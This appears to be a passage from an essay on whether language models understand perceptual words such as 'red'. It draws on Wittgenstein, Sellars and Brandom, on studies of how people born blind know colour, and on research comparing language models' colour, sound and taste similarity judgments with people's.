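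Philosophers disagree about whether following a rule requires a community. Saul Kripke's influential reading of Wittgenstein, which *Asymmetric Communication* adopts, holds that only a community's practice, and no fact about an isolated system, determines what counts as following a rule correctly. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who wrote a commentary on the *Investigations*, rejected this reading. They thought that a regular practice is enough and that a solitary person could have one. If Kripke is right, a model's competence with "red" can't be a fact about the model alone, because it also depends on how the model is related to other speakers.

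### The diary and the beetle

Perceptual words seem to be the obvious exception to the idea that a word's meaning is its use. Each speaker appears to have a private sample, such as how red looks or coffee tastes to them, and this sample may seem to give the word its meaning.

*Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes a conversation about what would happen if people showed no outward signs of pain. Nobody could teach a child the word "toothache", but a child who was a genius might invent a name for the sensation. Wittgenstein replies that the child couldn't make himself understood when he used the name, and asks whether he understands it himself if he can't explain it to anyone.

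In §258 Wittgenstein imagines writing "S" in a diary on every day when he has a certain sensation. He can't define "S" in words, so he concentrates on the sensation while he writes the sign, hoping to fix the connection in his memory. A week later he has a sensation and writes "S" again. If he has mistaken a different sensation for the old one, nothing can reveal the mistake, because his only check is the memory that may have misled him. He concludes that it makes no sense to speak of "right" here, because whatever seems right to him will be right.

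A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that every check ends in some act of recognition that nobody checks further. Someone who looks up a colour on a chart must still recognise the patch. If unchecked recognition is good enough there, Ayer thought, it should be good enough for the diary. The objection has some force, but the cases differ because the chart or another person can contradict my impression that a scarf is red, while nothing can contradict my impression that today's sensation is S.

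Wittgenstein illustrates the point in §293 with an example in which everyone has a box that nobody else can look into. Everyone calls what is in their box a "beetle" and says they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might hold different things, or things that constantly change, or nothing. If the word "beetle" still had a use among these people, that use wouldn't depend on what was in anybody's box.

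Suppose that tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another. Both learned "red" from the same tomatoes, both stop at the same traffic lights, and each accepts the other's corrections. According to the use theory, they mean the same thing by "red". Wittgenstein denies that the way red looks to each of them determines what the word means, though he doesn't deny that it looks some way to them.

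If he is right, a model's lack of any experience of red wouldn't by itself prevent it from knowing what "red" means. But the argument doesn't support crediting a model with meaning because one of its internal states regularly recurs when red things come up, since the diary keeper had roughly the same thing.

Chalmers could accept the beetle story and keep his view of Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. The public meaning of "red" might not depend on how red looks, even if fully grasping the concept requires having seen it. A use theorist can offer another explanation for some of what Mary lacks. When she first leaves her room, she can't pick out the red scarf by looking, and picking things out by looking is part of how people use the word.

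In 2020, Lowney and colleagues proposed that a neural network could handle a form of private language and answer Wittgenstein's objections. *Language Models and the Private Language Argument* (2025), a chapter in a collection edited by Brian Ball, Alice Helliwell and Alessandro Rossi, discusses their proposal and argues that neural networks capture well how a word's meaning depends on context. That seems a weaker claim than Lowney's, and easier to defend. A network's internal states aren't private in the sense that matters for Wittgenstein's diary example in §258, since anyone with access to the model can record them and compare today's with last week's. Such a comparison can establish that a state has recurred, but not that "red" is the right word for it, because that depends on how other people use "red".

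### Explaining a word is part of using it

Wittgenstein opens the *Blue Book* by asking what the meaning of a word is, and proposes to begin with what an explanation of its meaning looks like. His reason, given in §560 of the *Investigations*, is that the meaning of a word is what we explain when we explain its meaning. Anyone who wants to understand the word "meaning" should therefore look at what people call explanations of meaning.

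Most such explanations are ordinary and practical. Hacker considers a child who doesn't know the word "purple" and so can't follow the sentence "The curtains are purple". Some philosophers of language explain a sentence's meaning by stating when it is true, and would say that "The curtains are purple" is true if and only if the curtains are purple. The child learns nothing from this. Someone can help by pointing to a purple patch, saying that this is purple, and adding that the curtains are this colour. For Hacker, an explanation of meaning has to remove a misunderstanding or a gap in someone's understanding.

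A sample can be a complete explanation. Wittgenstein describes teaching someone "same" and "regular" by showing the same colours and shapes, having the learner find others, and encouraging or stopping them. He says that in doing this he communicates no less than he knows himself. On this view, a person who explains "purple" by pointing to a plum hasn't left out some better definition. A text-only model can't point, but it can name something whose colour the questioner already knows, and a model that produces images can show a patch of the colour.

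People explain words when using them, for instance to settle a disagreement or teach a child, so a person's explanations are part of the evidence about what they understand. Baker and Hacker list three criteria for understanding a word: using it correctly, explaining correctly what it means in a given context, and responding appropriately when others use it. For example, someone meets these criteria for "bitter" by calling black coffee bitter but not honey, by explaining that bitter is how strong coffee or grapefruit peel tastes, and by reaching for the sugar when a guest says the coffee is bitter.

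A criterion in this sense is more than a symptom, because meeting it is part of what people mean by "understanding". Someone can still meet a criterion on some occasion without understanding. Wittgenstein warns in §182 that the criteria for understanding are much more complicated than they seem at first sight. He describes prodigies who get the right answers to sums but can't say how, and asks whether we should deny that they calculate. He replies only that there is "a family of cases".

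On this account, applying a word competently is one of three signs of understanding it. This weakens the premise that whatever uses a word competently understands it, unless "uses" already includes explaining. Baker and Hacker's list doesn't settle whether a speaker who shows the other two signs but fails to explain the word still understands it, so that question needs a separate argument.

### The necktie seller

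Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher of the generation after Wittgenstein, gave a more detailed account of what using a colour word involves. *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* recounts that he divided what speakers do into three kinds of transition.

- A language entry transition goes from something outside language to something said, as when a woman sees a ripe tomato and says "That's red."
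- A move goes from one thing said to another, as when she infers from "It's red" that it isn't green.
- A language departure transition goes from something said to an action, as when someone asks her for the red one and she hands it over.

In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Sellars argued against the view that the entry transitions come first and are independent of the rest. On that view, a child would first learn to report how things look and then work out how things are. Tyler Burge called the paper "the most influential paper of the period" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*).

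Sellars tells the story of John, who sells neckties and has only seen them in daylight until he installs electric light. Under the new light, John shows his friend Jim a green tie. Jim says it isn't green and takes him outside, where John sees that it is blue. John suggests that the tie was green indoors and has changed colour, but Jim answers that taking a tie outside doesn't change its colour. The next time a customer asks about the tie indoors, John stifles the impulse to say "It's green" and says "It's blue", although he doesn't see that it is blue.

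In Sellars's example, John has no way to report what happens when he looks at the tie under the lamp until he learns to say "It looks green." According to Sellars, John is then expressing the same claim as "It's green" without endorsing it, not describing an inner green thing. So nobody could learn "looks green" without already having the concept of being green, which requires knowing something about the conditions in which people can tell a thing's colour by looking.

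If Sellars is right, even the simplest colour report depends on a good deal of other knowledge. He also held that a report counts as knowledge only if the speaker knows that her saying "This is green" in suitable conditions is a reliable sign that the thing is green, which is knowledge about her own use of the word. Critics have found this requirement too strong, since small children seem to know that grass is green without having any views about their own reliability. It is easier to accept the weaker requirement that a speaker be able to withdraw a report when she learns that the light was bad.

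A text-only model can reproduce the inferences in John's story, including the one about ties and doors, but it has no entry transitions from sight. A vision-language model has something like them, because it goes from a photograph to "The tie is green." Sellars's story suggests a test for such a model. An experimenter could show it a blue tie under a yellow lamp, mention the lamp, and see whether it switches from "is" to "looks," and does so only when the lighting gives it a reason to.

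### The parrot that says "red"

Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, imagines a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red and at no other time. The parrot applies the word as well as a person does, but it draws no conclusions from what it says. It doesn't infer that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green, and it doesn't treat "That's scarlet" as a reason for saying "That's red". In Sellars's terms, it makes entry transitions but no moves. Brandom concludes that the parrot is only making a noise in response to red things, not claiming that they are red.

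A text-only language model is closer to the reverse of this parrot, though people sometimes call language models parrots. The model makes inferences with perceptual words but lacks entry transitions, the steps from perceiving something to describing it. If the parrot lacked only inferences, a vision-language model would already have what the parrot is missing.

Some philosophers think a model that used perceptual words as we do would still lack something, because behaving as a practice requires is different from being answerable to its norms. Wittgenstein imagines two people from a tribe without games who sit at a chessboard and go through the moves of a game. An onlooker who knew chess would say they were playing. Wittgenstein then imagines them yelling and stamping instead, in a way that rules could translate back into legal chess moves, and asks what right anyone would have to call this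 a game. It seems that a performance can match a set of rules without anyone following them.

Harnad made a similar point about a thermostat, which has no rule written inside it. *Asymmetric Communication* argues that what the machine lacks lies outside it, because following the rule of addition requires taking part in a practice where others can assess and correct an answer and ask for its justification. A calculator that displays the wrong sum has malfunctioned, but nobody expects it to justify the answer.

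In §54 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks how someone watching an unfamiliar game could distinguish mistakes from correct play, and answers that the players' behaviour gives signs. His example is the way people act when they correct a slip of the tongue, which a stranger could recognise without knowing the language. Similarly, a speaker who calls a scarf brown, looks again and says "No, dark red" treats her first answer as wrong.

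Chatbots often withdraw answers too when a user objects, but this alone is weak evidence, because a model that gives up right answers as readily as wrong ones is reacting to the objection and not to the colour of the scarf. To tell which it is doing, an experimenter would have to make both justified and unjustified corrections. If a model resisted only the unjustified ones and gave relevant reasons, its behaviour would be hard to distinguish from that of someone who answers to the norm.

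### Meaning without reference

The idea that a word's place among other words could be enough for meaning is older than language models. *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* quotes the philosopher Kristóf Nyíri, who wrote in 1971 that a word's meaning depends on its place in the whole set of possible sentences. It also reports Reto Gubelmann's 2022 argument that word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, systematically reflect how the words are used. Gubelmann thinks that whether something understands language depends on how well it adapts to many different linguistic tasks.

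Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill made the best-known case for models in the same year, in "Meaning without reference in large language models". They hold that a concept's meaning comes from its conceptual role, which is the way a system's internal states relate to one another. They argue that reference can't be essential because many words that people find meaningful refer to nothing they can identify. On their view, we can't determine what a model's words mean from its design or the task of predicting the next word, so we have to examine the relations among its internal states.

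This differs from Wittgenstein's view more than the similar wording suggests. Conceptual roles are inside a system, while use in his sense is public and includes actions such as fetching apples. The argument from words without referents is also weaker for perceptual words than for words like "justice", because "red" applies to things. Someone who knew all its relations to other words but couldn't apply it to anything, even with help, would have missed much of its use. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that they claim only that models capture important aspects of meaning. This modest claim is plausible for "red", but it doesn't show that a text-only model has the word's whole meaning.

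*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) sorts the debate into five positions. It separates inferential semantics, which concerns relations among pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns how words relate to the world or to some representation of it. One position is that models can inherit reference from people through chains of communication, like those that let people refer to uranium they have never been near. Philosophers such as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold this view.

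| Position | Do a model's words have inferential meaning? | Do they refer? | Who holds it, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Inference only | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Mapping | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure resembles the structure of what the words are about | Lyre |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, because the words come from people who refer with them | Cappelen and Dever |
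| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

Søgaard thinks the syntax-only position is hard to maintain, and suspects that its defenders really mean the inference-only one. A model is too small to memorise most of its training text, so it must predict missing words some other way, and he thinks this takes knowledge of how meanings are related. To infer that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle, a system has to represent cars as vehicles.

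He uses translation to argue against those who think models learn inference but nothing more. Researchers have matched words across languages by aligning the geometry of separately trained models, without giving the program any pairs of translations. He says this wouldn't work if models learned only syntax and inference, so they must have learned something else. He calls it weak referential semantics, because it relates words to other representations and not directly to the world. The argument seems incomplete, because if English and German speakers draw similar inferences with their colour words, the two geometries might match for that reason alone.

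Søgaard objects that the chatbots-only position allows two identical models to differ in whether their words refer. Suppose feedback training leaves a model unchanged because it was already doing as well as it could. Coelho Mollo and Millière would have to say that the trained model's words refer but those of its untrained copy don't. Søgaard finds this absurd, but they needn't agree, since a perfect forgery differs from a genuine banknote only in its history. Still, most people expect understanding to be unlike money in this respect, and if the models differ only in their history, it is hard to see how that difference could affect what either can do with "red".

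Søgaard defends a sixth position, that both internal structure and links to speakers provide reference. He suggests that proper names get their reference more naturally through chains of speakers, and colour words through the model's internal map. This fits the finding that text-only models partly reproduce the arrangement of human colour space. A use theorist will be less satisfied with what he counts as inferential meaning, which requires only a map that covers many everyday concepts and has relations people can interpret. He says that WordNet, a database of how English words are related, can be such a map, but WordNet doesn't use words, and it would be odd to say that it understands "scarlet".

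### Whether a model can be a player

*Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* argues that conversation can supply the use that language models otherwise lack. People and chatbots both make mistakes when they talk and have ways of clearing them up, and the paper treats them as jointly responsible for constructing meaning. On this account, a language model may have no semantics by itself but does have semantics in dialogue with people.

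*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) denies that the responsibility is shared. It accepts that people and models communicate and that their exchanges are a kind of language-game, but argues that only the people carry its norms. It gives three conditions: people alone enforce what counts as correct, people alone bear commitments and answer for the consequences, and a model's output has no standing until a person takes it up. Suppose a decorator asks a chatbot for a warm red, orders the paint it recommends, and the client finds the walls pink. The client will blame the decorator, and on this account the mistake isn't the chatbot's own, even though it gave a bad answer.

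The paper holds that greater capability wouldn't change any of this, and that more fluent models only make it easier to forget. Accurate self-explanations wouldn't change it either, since a model might report its own states correctly without being committed to what it reports. Taking part in the norms means being someone whom others can challenge and sanction, and no test of behaviour can establish that position. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give it to a machine.

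This protects the view from experimental refutation, but it also limits what the view can explain about "red". Two models might both lack standing even though one uses the word perfectly and the other calls grass red. They seem to differ in their grasp of the word, but the three conditions don't distinguish between them. The uptake condition is also doubtful, because if a woman writes "The scarf is red" on a note that nobody ever reads, her sentence is still true or false.

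Children raise a further problem, because a two-year-old who calls an orange "red" isn't accountable as a decorator is, yet adults treat the word as the child's own and correct it. Wittgenstein describes teaching a first language as training, without explanations, and models are also shaped by training, though of a different kind. One could answer that the child is becoming a full participant, whose mistakes will count as its own. But then standing depends partly on how adults treat the child, and if people came to treat models the same way, the asymmetry might shrink without any change in what the models could do.

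People can also be accountable for how they use a perceptual word without being able to apply it by perception. Someone born blind can promise to bring the red scarf, be wrong about which one it is, and have to answer for the mistake. They are full participants in the practice of using color words, although they can't make Sellars's transition from seeing a scarf to calling it red.

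## What people born blind know about colour words

People born blind learn the word "red" from language alone, so they are the closest human comparison to a text-only model. Philosophers once thought blind people could learn very little about colour this way. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke describes a studious blind man who asked his friends and consulted his books about colours until he boasted that he knew what "scarlet" meant. When a friend asked what scarlet was, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

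Locke thought that simple ideas such as scarlet can enter the mind only through the senses, and that no definition can supply one to somebody who lacks the sense. David Hume turned this into a general rule in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he held that every simple idea copies an earlier impression. People born blind must therefore lack the ideas of colours. If the meaning of "scarlet" is an idea in the speaker's mind, as Locke believed, then someone born blind who says "scarlet" doesn't know what the word means.

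The blind man's comparison of scarlet to a trumpet is better than Locke allows, though. Both are striking, and sighted people make such comparisons too. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that sighted people judge red heavier than yellow, and that people blind from an early age do too, though less strongly. Locke's blind man may have picked up a real association of the word, but he was wrong to offer it as the word's meaning.

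### A blind child and the word "look"

In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl named Kelli, who used "look" and "see" from an early age. When they told her to look up, she raised her hands, while blindfolded sighted children raised their faces. When they told her to touch an object but not look at it, she only tapped it. She ran her hands all over it after they told her she could look.

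Kelli took "look" to mean exploring with the hands when the word applied to her, a sensible guess for a child who learns about things by touch, but she didn't think other people looked with their hands. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, recount that at four she knew colour was a property of physical objects that people can perceive only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

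Kelli accepted that cars and dogs have colours and denied that ideas and stories do. She might have memorised that milk is white, but adults presumably don't tell small children that stories have no colour, so she must have worked out from how people talk which things can have one. Her case refutes the claim that a blind child could learn only a list of facts, though one child can't show what blind children usually learn.

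### Warm colours, cool colours and twinkling

Adults born blind also know something about which colours are alike. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked 16 college students born blind to judge the similarity of colour words. She then used multidimensional scaling to place the words on a map, with words judged similar close together. The map roughly reproduced the colour wheel, which runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper found in 1992 that blind participants distinguished warm colours from cool ones. In 2018 Armin Saysani and colleagues again obtained something like a colour wheel. However, van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) report in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* that only some blind people's judgements are accurate enough to produce one.

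Van Paridon and colleagues wanted to know whether people could learn such things from language. They took ratings that Saysani's group had collected from 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people, who placed nine colour words on 17 scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. Then they calculated where each colour should fall on each scale, using only word embeddings that a program had learned from text. For "blue" on the scale from cold to hot, the calculation is

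score(blue) = cos(**hot** − **cold**, **blue**),

where each word in bold stands for its embedding. The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, from −1 to 1, so a higher score puts blue nearer the hot end.

The scores predicted both groups' ratings. With embeddings trained on fiction, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score went with a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted participants' ratings and 0.46 in blind participants' ratings. When van Paridon and colleagues controlled for the pairs that people readily give in word-association tests, the figures fell only to 0.58 and 0.37, so a few stock pairs, such as green and unripe, don't seem to account for most of the relationship.

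Text predicts sighted people's answers better than blind people's, even though blind people depend more on language. One likely reason is that the blind participants agreed less with one another, so no single set of scores could fit them all closely. How much people learn from books in particular is also unclear. Van Paridon and colleagues tested 100 sighted students, and those who read more fiction did not give ratings closer to the scores from fiction.

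People born blind and sighted people can agree very closely on words about light. In 2019 Marina Bedny and colleagues published similarity ratings of verbs by 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people, and compared both with the ratings of a separate sighted group. For verbs such as "twinkle" and "glow", the correlation with the separate group was 0.93 for blind raters and 0.91 for sighted ones, as Bao and Hasson (2024) report in *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling*. When Bao and Hasson reanalysed the ratings, they found that blind and sighted people differed less on these verbs, which seem the most visual, than on verbs of motion such as "float" and "bounce", to which blind people gave more social and mental associations.

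### Polar bears, elephants and bananas

Blind people do much worse when they have to know the colours of particular things. Kim and colleagues gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the animals by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They measured how closely each person's piles matched those of the sighted group, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

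| Sorting by | Average match for sighted participants | Average match for blind participants |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Sighted participants put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white, and pigs and flamingos together as pink. Blind participants didn't sort the animals this way. They didn't share a different system either, since agreement within their group on the colour piles was only 0.18.

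This result is evidence against the idea that blind people learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. If they did, they should have known colours best, because colour was the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles with one or two words and mostly chose the same ones, whereas their labels for shapes were long and varied.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. A blind person who knows that ostriches are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but can't infer that swans are white from knowing that they are birds, because birds come in many colours. The errors fit this account. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the odd shape, most blind participants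 chose the giraffe, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while three-quarters of sighted participants said that sharks have skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily.

However, sighted people may not mention animals' colours often enough for anyone to learn them from language, even if the colours are easy to describe. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied to the study in a letter whose title states that sighted people's language "is not helpful" for learning typical animal colours. This is plausible, since writers rarely mention, for example, that a violin is brown.

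Locke had another explanation, which Kim and colleagues admit they can't fully rule out. A sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect the fact to a memory of white, while a blind person can only connect one word to another, which may make the fact harder to remember. This can't be the full explanation, because blind people do remember other facts about colour, including which colours are warm.

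Even blind people who know an object's colour make less use of it than sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but didn't use colour when asked to sort them into groups. Knowing that lemons are yellow helps a sighted shopper spot them, but it is seldom useful to someone blind.

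### Why stop signs are red

In a second study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) compared people's knowledge of what colours things are with their knowledge of why they are those colours. According to Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people named common colours for 54 objects. Nearly all the sighted participants said bananas were yellow, but only half of the blind participants did.

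The groups agreed much more about how colours vary. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to have the same colour, but not two books. To check that participants weren't repeating what they had heard about familiar objects, Kim's team invented new ones. Participants imagined a remote island where people used green gems called "Enlies" for power and yellow devices called "Kanpas" to spray chemicals in the home, then judged whether the next gem or device of the same kind would have the same colour. Blind and sighted people again answered alike. They had never heard of these objects before, so they must have applied a general understanding of when objects of the same kind share a colour.

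The two groups also gave similar explanations. When asked why a natural object had its colour, about a third of each group said that it just is that way, and about as many described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For things like stop signs, about half of each group appealed to convention and a quarter to visibility. Blind people may have learned some of these explanations at school, as sighted people do, but participants' answers about the island objects show that they could apply the same kind of thinking to new cases.

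Blind participants could give a good explanation without knowing the right colour. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) mentions one who thought polar bears were black and gave a coherent reason. This participant's explanation agreed with the wrong answer, whereas a speaker who defines a word correctly and then uses it in a way that conflicts with the definition is inconsistent.

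Bedny, the study's senior author, concluded in a statement published by the National Eye Institute (2021) that "talking to people conveys in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts." Locke expected the opposite, that a blind person would learn shallow facts about colour without understanding it in depth.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, extended the idea to how many colours a thing has. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people about 30 pairs of objects, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helps one object do its job but is useless or distracting in the other. Both groups estimated that the first kind of object has more colours, by about the same margin. Blind people's estimates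 correlated at 0.82 with separate ratings of how useful colourfulness would be, and sighted people's at 0.84.

The researchers also gave the same questions to a version of GPT-4 trained only on text. Like the human participants, it gave more colours to the objects that needed them, but its estimates matched people's less closely than the blind participants' estimates matched those of the sighted. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model reasons about a maker's intentions or draws on its vast training text.

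In the sample explanations, a sighted participant said that instruction manuals were not too colourful "from my experience". A blind participant said that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention, which someone can know without seeing. GPT-4 explained its answer about manuals by describing "most I've seen", which only a sighted person could truthfully say. This one example doesn't show how often GPT-4 does this, but the blind participants' printed examples contain no comparable mistake.

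### What Mary would still learn

Locke and Hume could accept nearly all of these findings. They could say that blind people know a great deal *about* red, such as that people see it in ripe tomatoes and that it resembles orange, but still have no idea *of* red, just as a detective can know a lot about a burglar without knowing who it is. The experiments refute the view that blind people's knowledge of colour is shallow, but they don't test whether blind people lack something that talk can't provide.

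Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary is designed to isolate that missing experience. She knows all the physical facts about colour but has only lived in a black-and-white room. Half of the people born blind whom Kim's team tested didn't call bananas yellow, but more testimony could fill gaps like that in their knowledge. Mary has no such gaps, yet most people think she still learns something when she first sees a tomato.

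Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued in the 1980s that Mary gains abilities but no new information. On their view, knowing what red is like is being able to recognise, remember and imagine it. One advantage of this view is that other people can partly test her progress. But it seems to conflate knowing what a colour is like with having these abilities. Somebody looking at a particular shade of red knows what it is like at that moment, even if an hour later they couldn't imagine it or tell it from the next shade on a paint chart.

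In Martine Nida-Rümelin's story, Marianna has lived without colours and first sees them in a house decorated with arbitrary patches, where there is nothing whose colour she already knows. When she sees a red patch, she knows what it is like to see that colour, but she may still wonder whether people call it "red" or "blue". So having the experience isn't enough for understanding the word. She also has to connect the two, and until she does, a blind person with a good grasp of ordinary colour talk uses "red" as well as she does.

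### Four grades of mastery

The cases separate four things that a speaker may have when they know the word "red".

- **Associations.** The speaker connects "red" with tomatoes, blood and heat, and places it nearer to orange than to green.
- **Inferences and explanations.** The speaker can conclude that a scarf that is red all over isn't also green all over, that nobody can feel its colour, and that the next stop sign will probably match the last. They can also say why.
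- **Recognition by sight.** The speaker can pick out red things by looking, including unfamiliar ones.
- **Knowing what the experience is like.** The speaker knows how red looks.

Speakers needn't acquire these abilities in a fixed order. Young sighted children see colours long before they can name them reliably. According to *The Enigma of Number*, they say "yellow banana", as blind children do, but can't pick out new objects by colour. Brandom's parrot, which says "That's red" whenever it sees something red, can recognise red things but can't infer anything from their being red.

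| | Associations | Inferences and explanations | Recognition by sight | What red is like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult born blind | Many, with gaps | Yes | No | No |
| Mary in her room | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Marianna among the patches | Yes | Yes | Not under the name "red" | Yes, but not under the name "red" |
| Young sighted child | Some | Few | Unreliable | Yes |
| Brandom's parrot | No | No | Yes | Unknown |

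Suppose a woman blind from birth asks a shop assistant for a red scarf to match her gloves. She turns down a maroon one when the assistant says it is darker than the gloves, and asks whether the red will fade in the wash. We would ordinarily say she knows what "red" means. However, *Consensus Paper* points out that someone blind from birth can't match a shirt to trousers by colour, which is easy for sighted people. She has to rely on the assistant to match colours, much as people rely on experts to tell elms from beeches.

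In ordinary usage, therefore, knowing a colour word requires recognising the colour by sight only for people who can see colours normally. If a customer with normal colour vision kept handing over green scarves in good light when asked for red ones, and wasn't joking, the shop assistant would conclude that he didn't know the word "red", however well he could explain why stop signs are red.

Inference is harder to do without. Someone who thought a scarf could be both red all over and green all over, or that she could feel whether it was red, would seem not to know what sort of word "red" is. But inference alone doesn't settle which colour a speaker is talking about, because most of what follows from "It's red" has a counterpart for "It's green". For that she also needs associations, though she can be wrong about some of them. If she thinks bananas are blue, she has probably made a mistake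 about bananas, but if she also thinks the sea is yellow and lemons are purple, she may have the words mixed up.

People don't usually check whether someone knows what red is like, and they couldn't do so directly. Two people could see tomatoes differently and still shop together without trouble. Many people would still say that a blind person can't fully understand red. They seem to mean the colour rather than the word, and they are probably right about the colour. But understanding the word isn't entirely separate from knowing the colour. Someone who says "You can't imagine how red the sky was" is asking the listener to call up an experience, and a listener who can't do so understands less of what the speaker is trying to convey.

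If a text-only model had the right associations and inferences, it would be unfair to deny that it understood "red" merely because it can't recognise red things, since we don't apply that test to blind people. But the comparison is imperfect, because a blind speaker can hear, touch and taste. She therefore knows what it is to sense a quality and can think of colour as another one, which a text-only model may be unable to do. A vision-language model is more like the sighted customer, so by ordinary standards it would have to find the red scarf to count as understanding "red".

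## How well language models use perceptual words

Researchers can test a vision-language model by asking it to name colours and find things by colour. A text-only model can't take that test, so researchers have mostly tested whether it rates the same colours, sounds and tastes as similar that people do. They call the pattern of which qualities are close together and which are far apart a similarity structure.

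### Comparing two tables of distances

To compare two similarity structures, a researcher tabulates the distance between every pair of items in each structure, then measures how well the two tables agree. Suppose the researcher gets the following distances between "red", "orange" and "blue" from people and from a model, each set in its own units.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 2 | 1 |
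| red–blue | 8 | 6 |
| orange–blue | 9 | 5 |

The units don't matter if the researcher compares only the order of the distances. In both sets, red–orange is shorter than red–blue and orange–blue, but the sets differ on which of those two is longer. Kendall's tau, a common measure, is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total number of comparisons. Here, two comparisons agree and one disagrees, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Identical orders would give 1, unrelated orders about 0, and reversed orders −1.

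Mostafa Abdou and colleagues used this measure in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, with the 18 colour words that American English speakers used most when naming 330 colour chips. For the human side, they placed each word at the average position of the chips given that name in CIELAB, a colour map whose axes run from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow. Distances on this map roughly reflect how different two colours look. For the models, they compared the lists of numbers that three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, computed for each word.

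The best match was 0.33, as in the example, so about two comparisons in three came out the same way. That figure overstates the typical match. It came from one layer of RoBERTa when the word appeared without a sentence, and the average over all layers in that condition was close to zero. With sentences around the words, BERT and ELECTRA averaged between 0.16 and 0.20. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it was real, but it came mostly from broad groupings. In BERT, as in colour space, "violet" was near "purple", "lavender" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "black", but the order within such groups often differed between the two.

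Larger models matched colour space better than smaller ones, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. The match was worse for colour words that often appear in fixed combinations, perhaps because a model learns little about how white looks from phrases like "white wine".

### Ratings of sounds, colours and tastes

Later models could answer questions, so researchers could ask them for similarity judgments directly. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three examples of human ratings, then asked them to rate more pairs. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and correlated the averages with people's judgments. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell in perfect proportion.

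| What they compared | Best correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch of 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness of 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| 16 spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Sounds of 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

GPT-4 predicted people's ratings of consonants about as well as people predicted one another's. When Marjieh and colleagues split their human raters into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at only 0.46. They had no such check for flavours or instruments, so the lower figures there may reflect gaps in what the models learned, disagreement among people, or both.

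The colour result came from models judging hex codes such as #FF0000, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour, rather than words such as "red" and "purple". A program could do fairly well by comparing the digits, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Pitch is also easy to express in numbers, but GPT-3 rated tones exactly an octave apart as more alike than tones slightly closer together, as Western listeners do. Subtracting one frequency from another wouldn't produce that pattern, so GPT-3 presumably learned it from writing about music.

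Flavours have no such code. The human participants had compared substances such as salt, sugar and bitter quinine, so a model would have needed information about how these taste relative to one another. A correlation of 0.54 suggests that it had some, though clearly less than it had about pitch.

### Which words people experience through the senses

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 words. They used existing ratings of how pleasant, exciting and easy to imagine each word is, and the Lancaster norms, which rate how strongly each word relates to each sense and to movements of each part of the body. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where several of the researchers work, the models agreed with people most on features unrelated to the senses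 or movement, less on sensory features and least on motor features.

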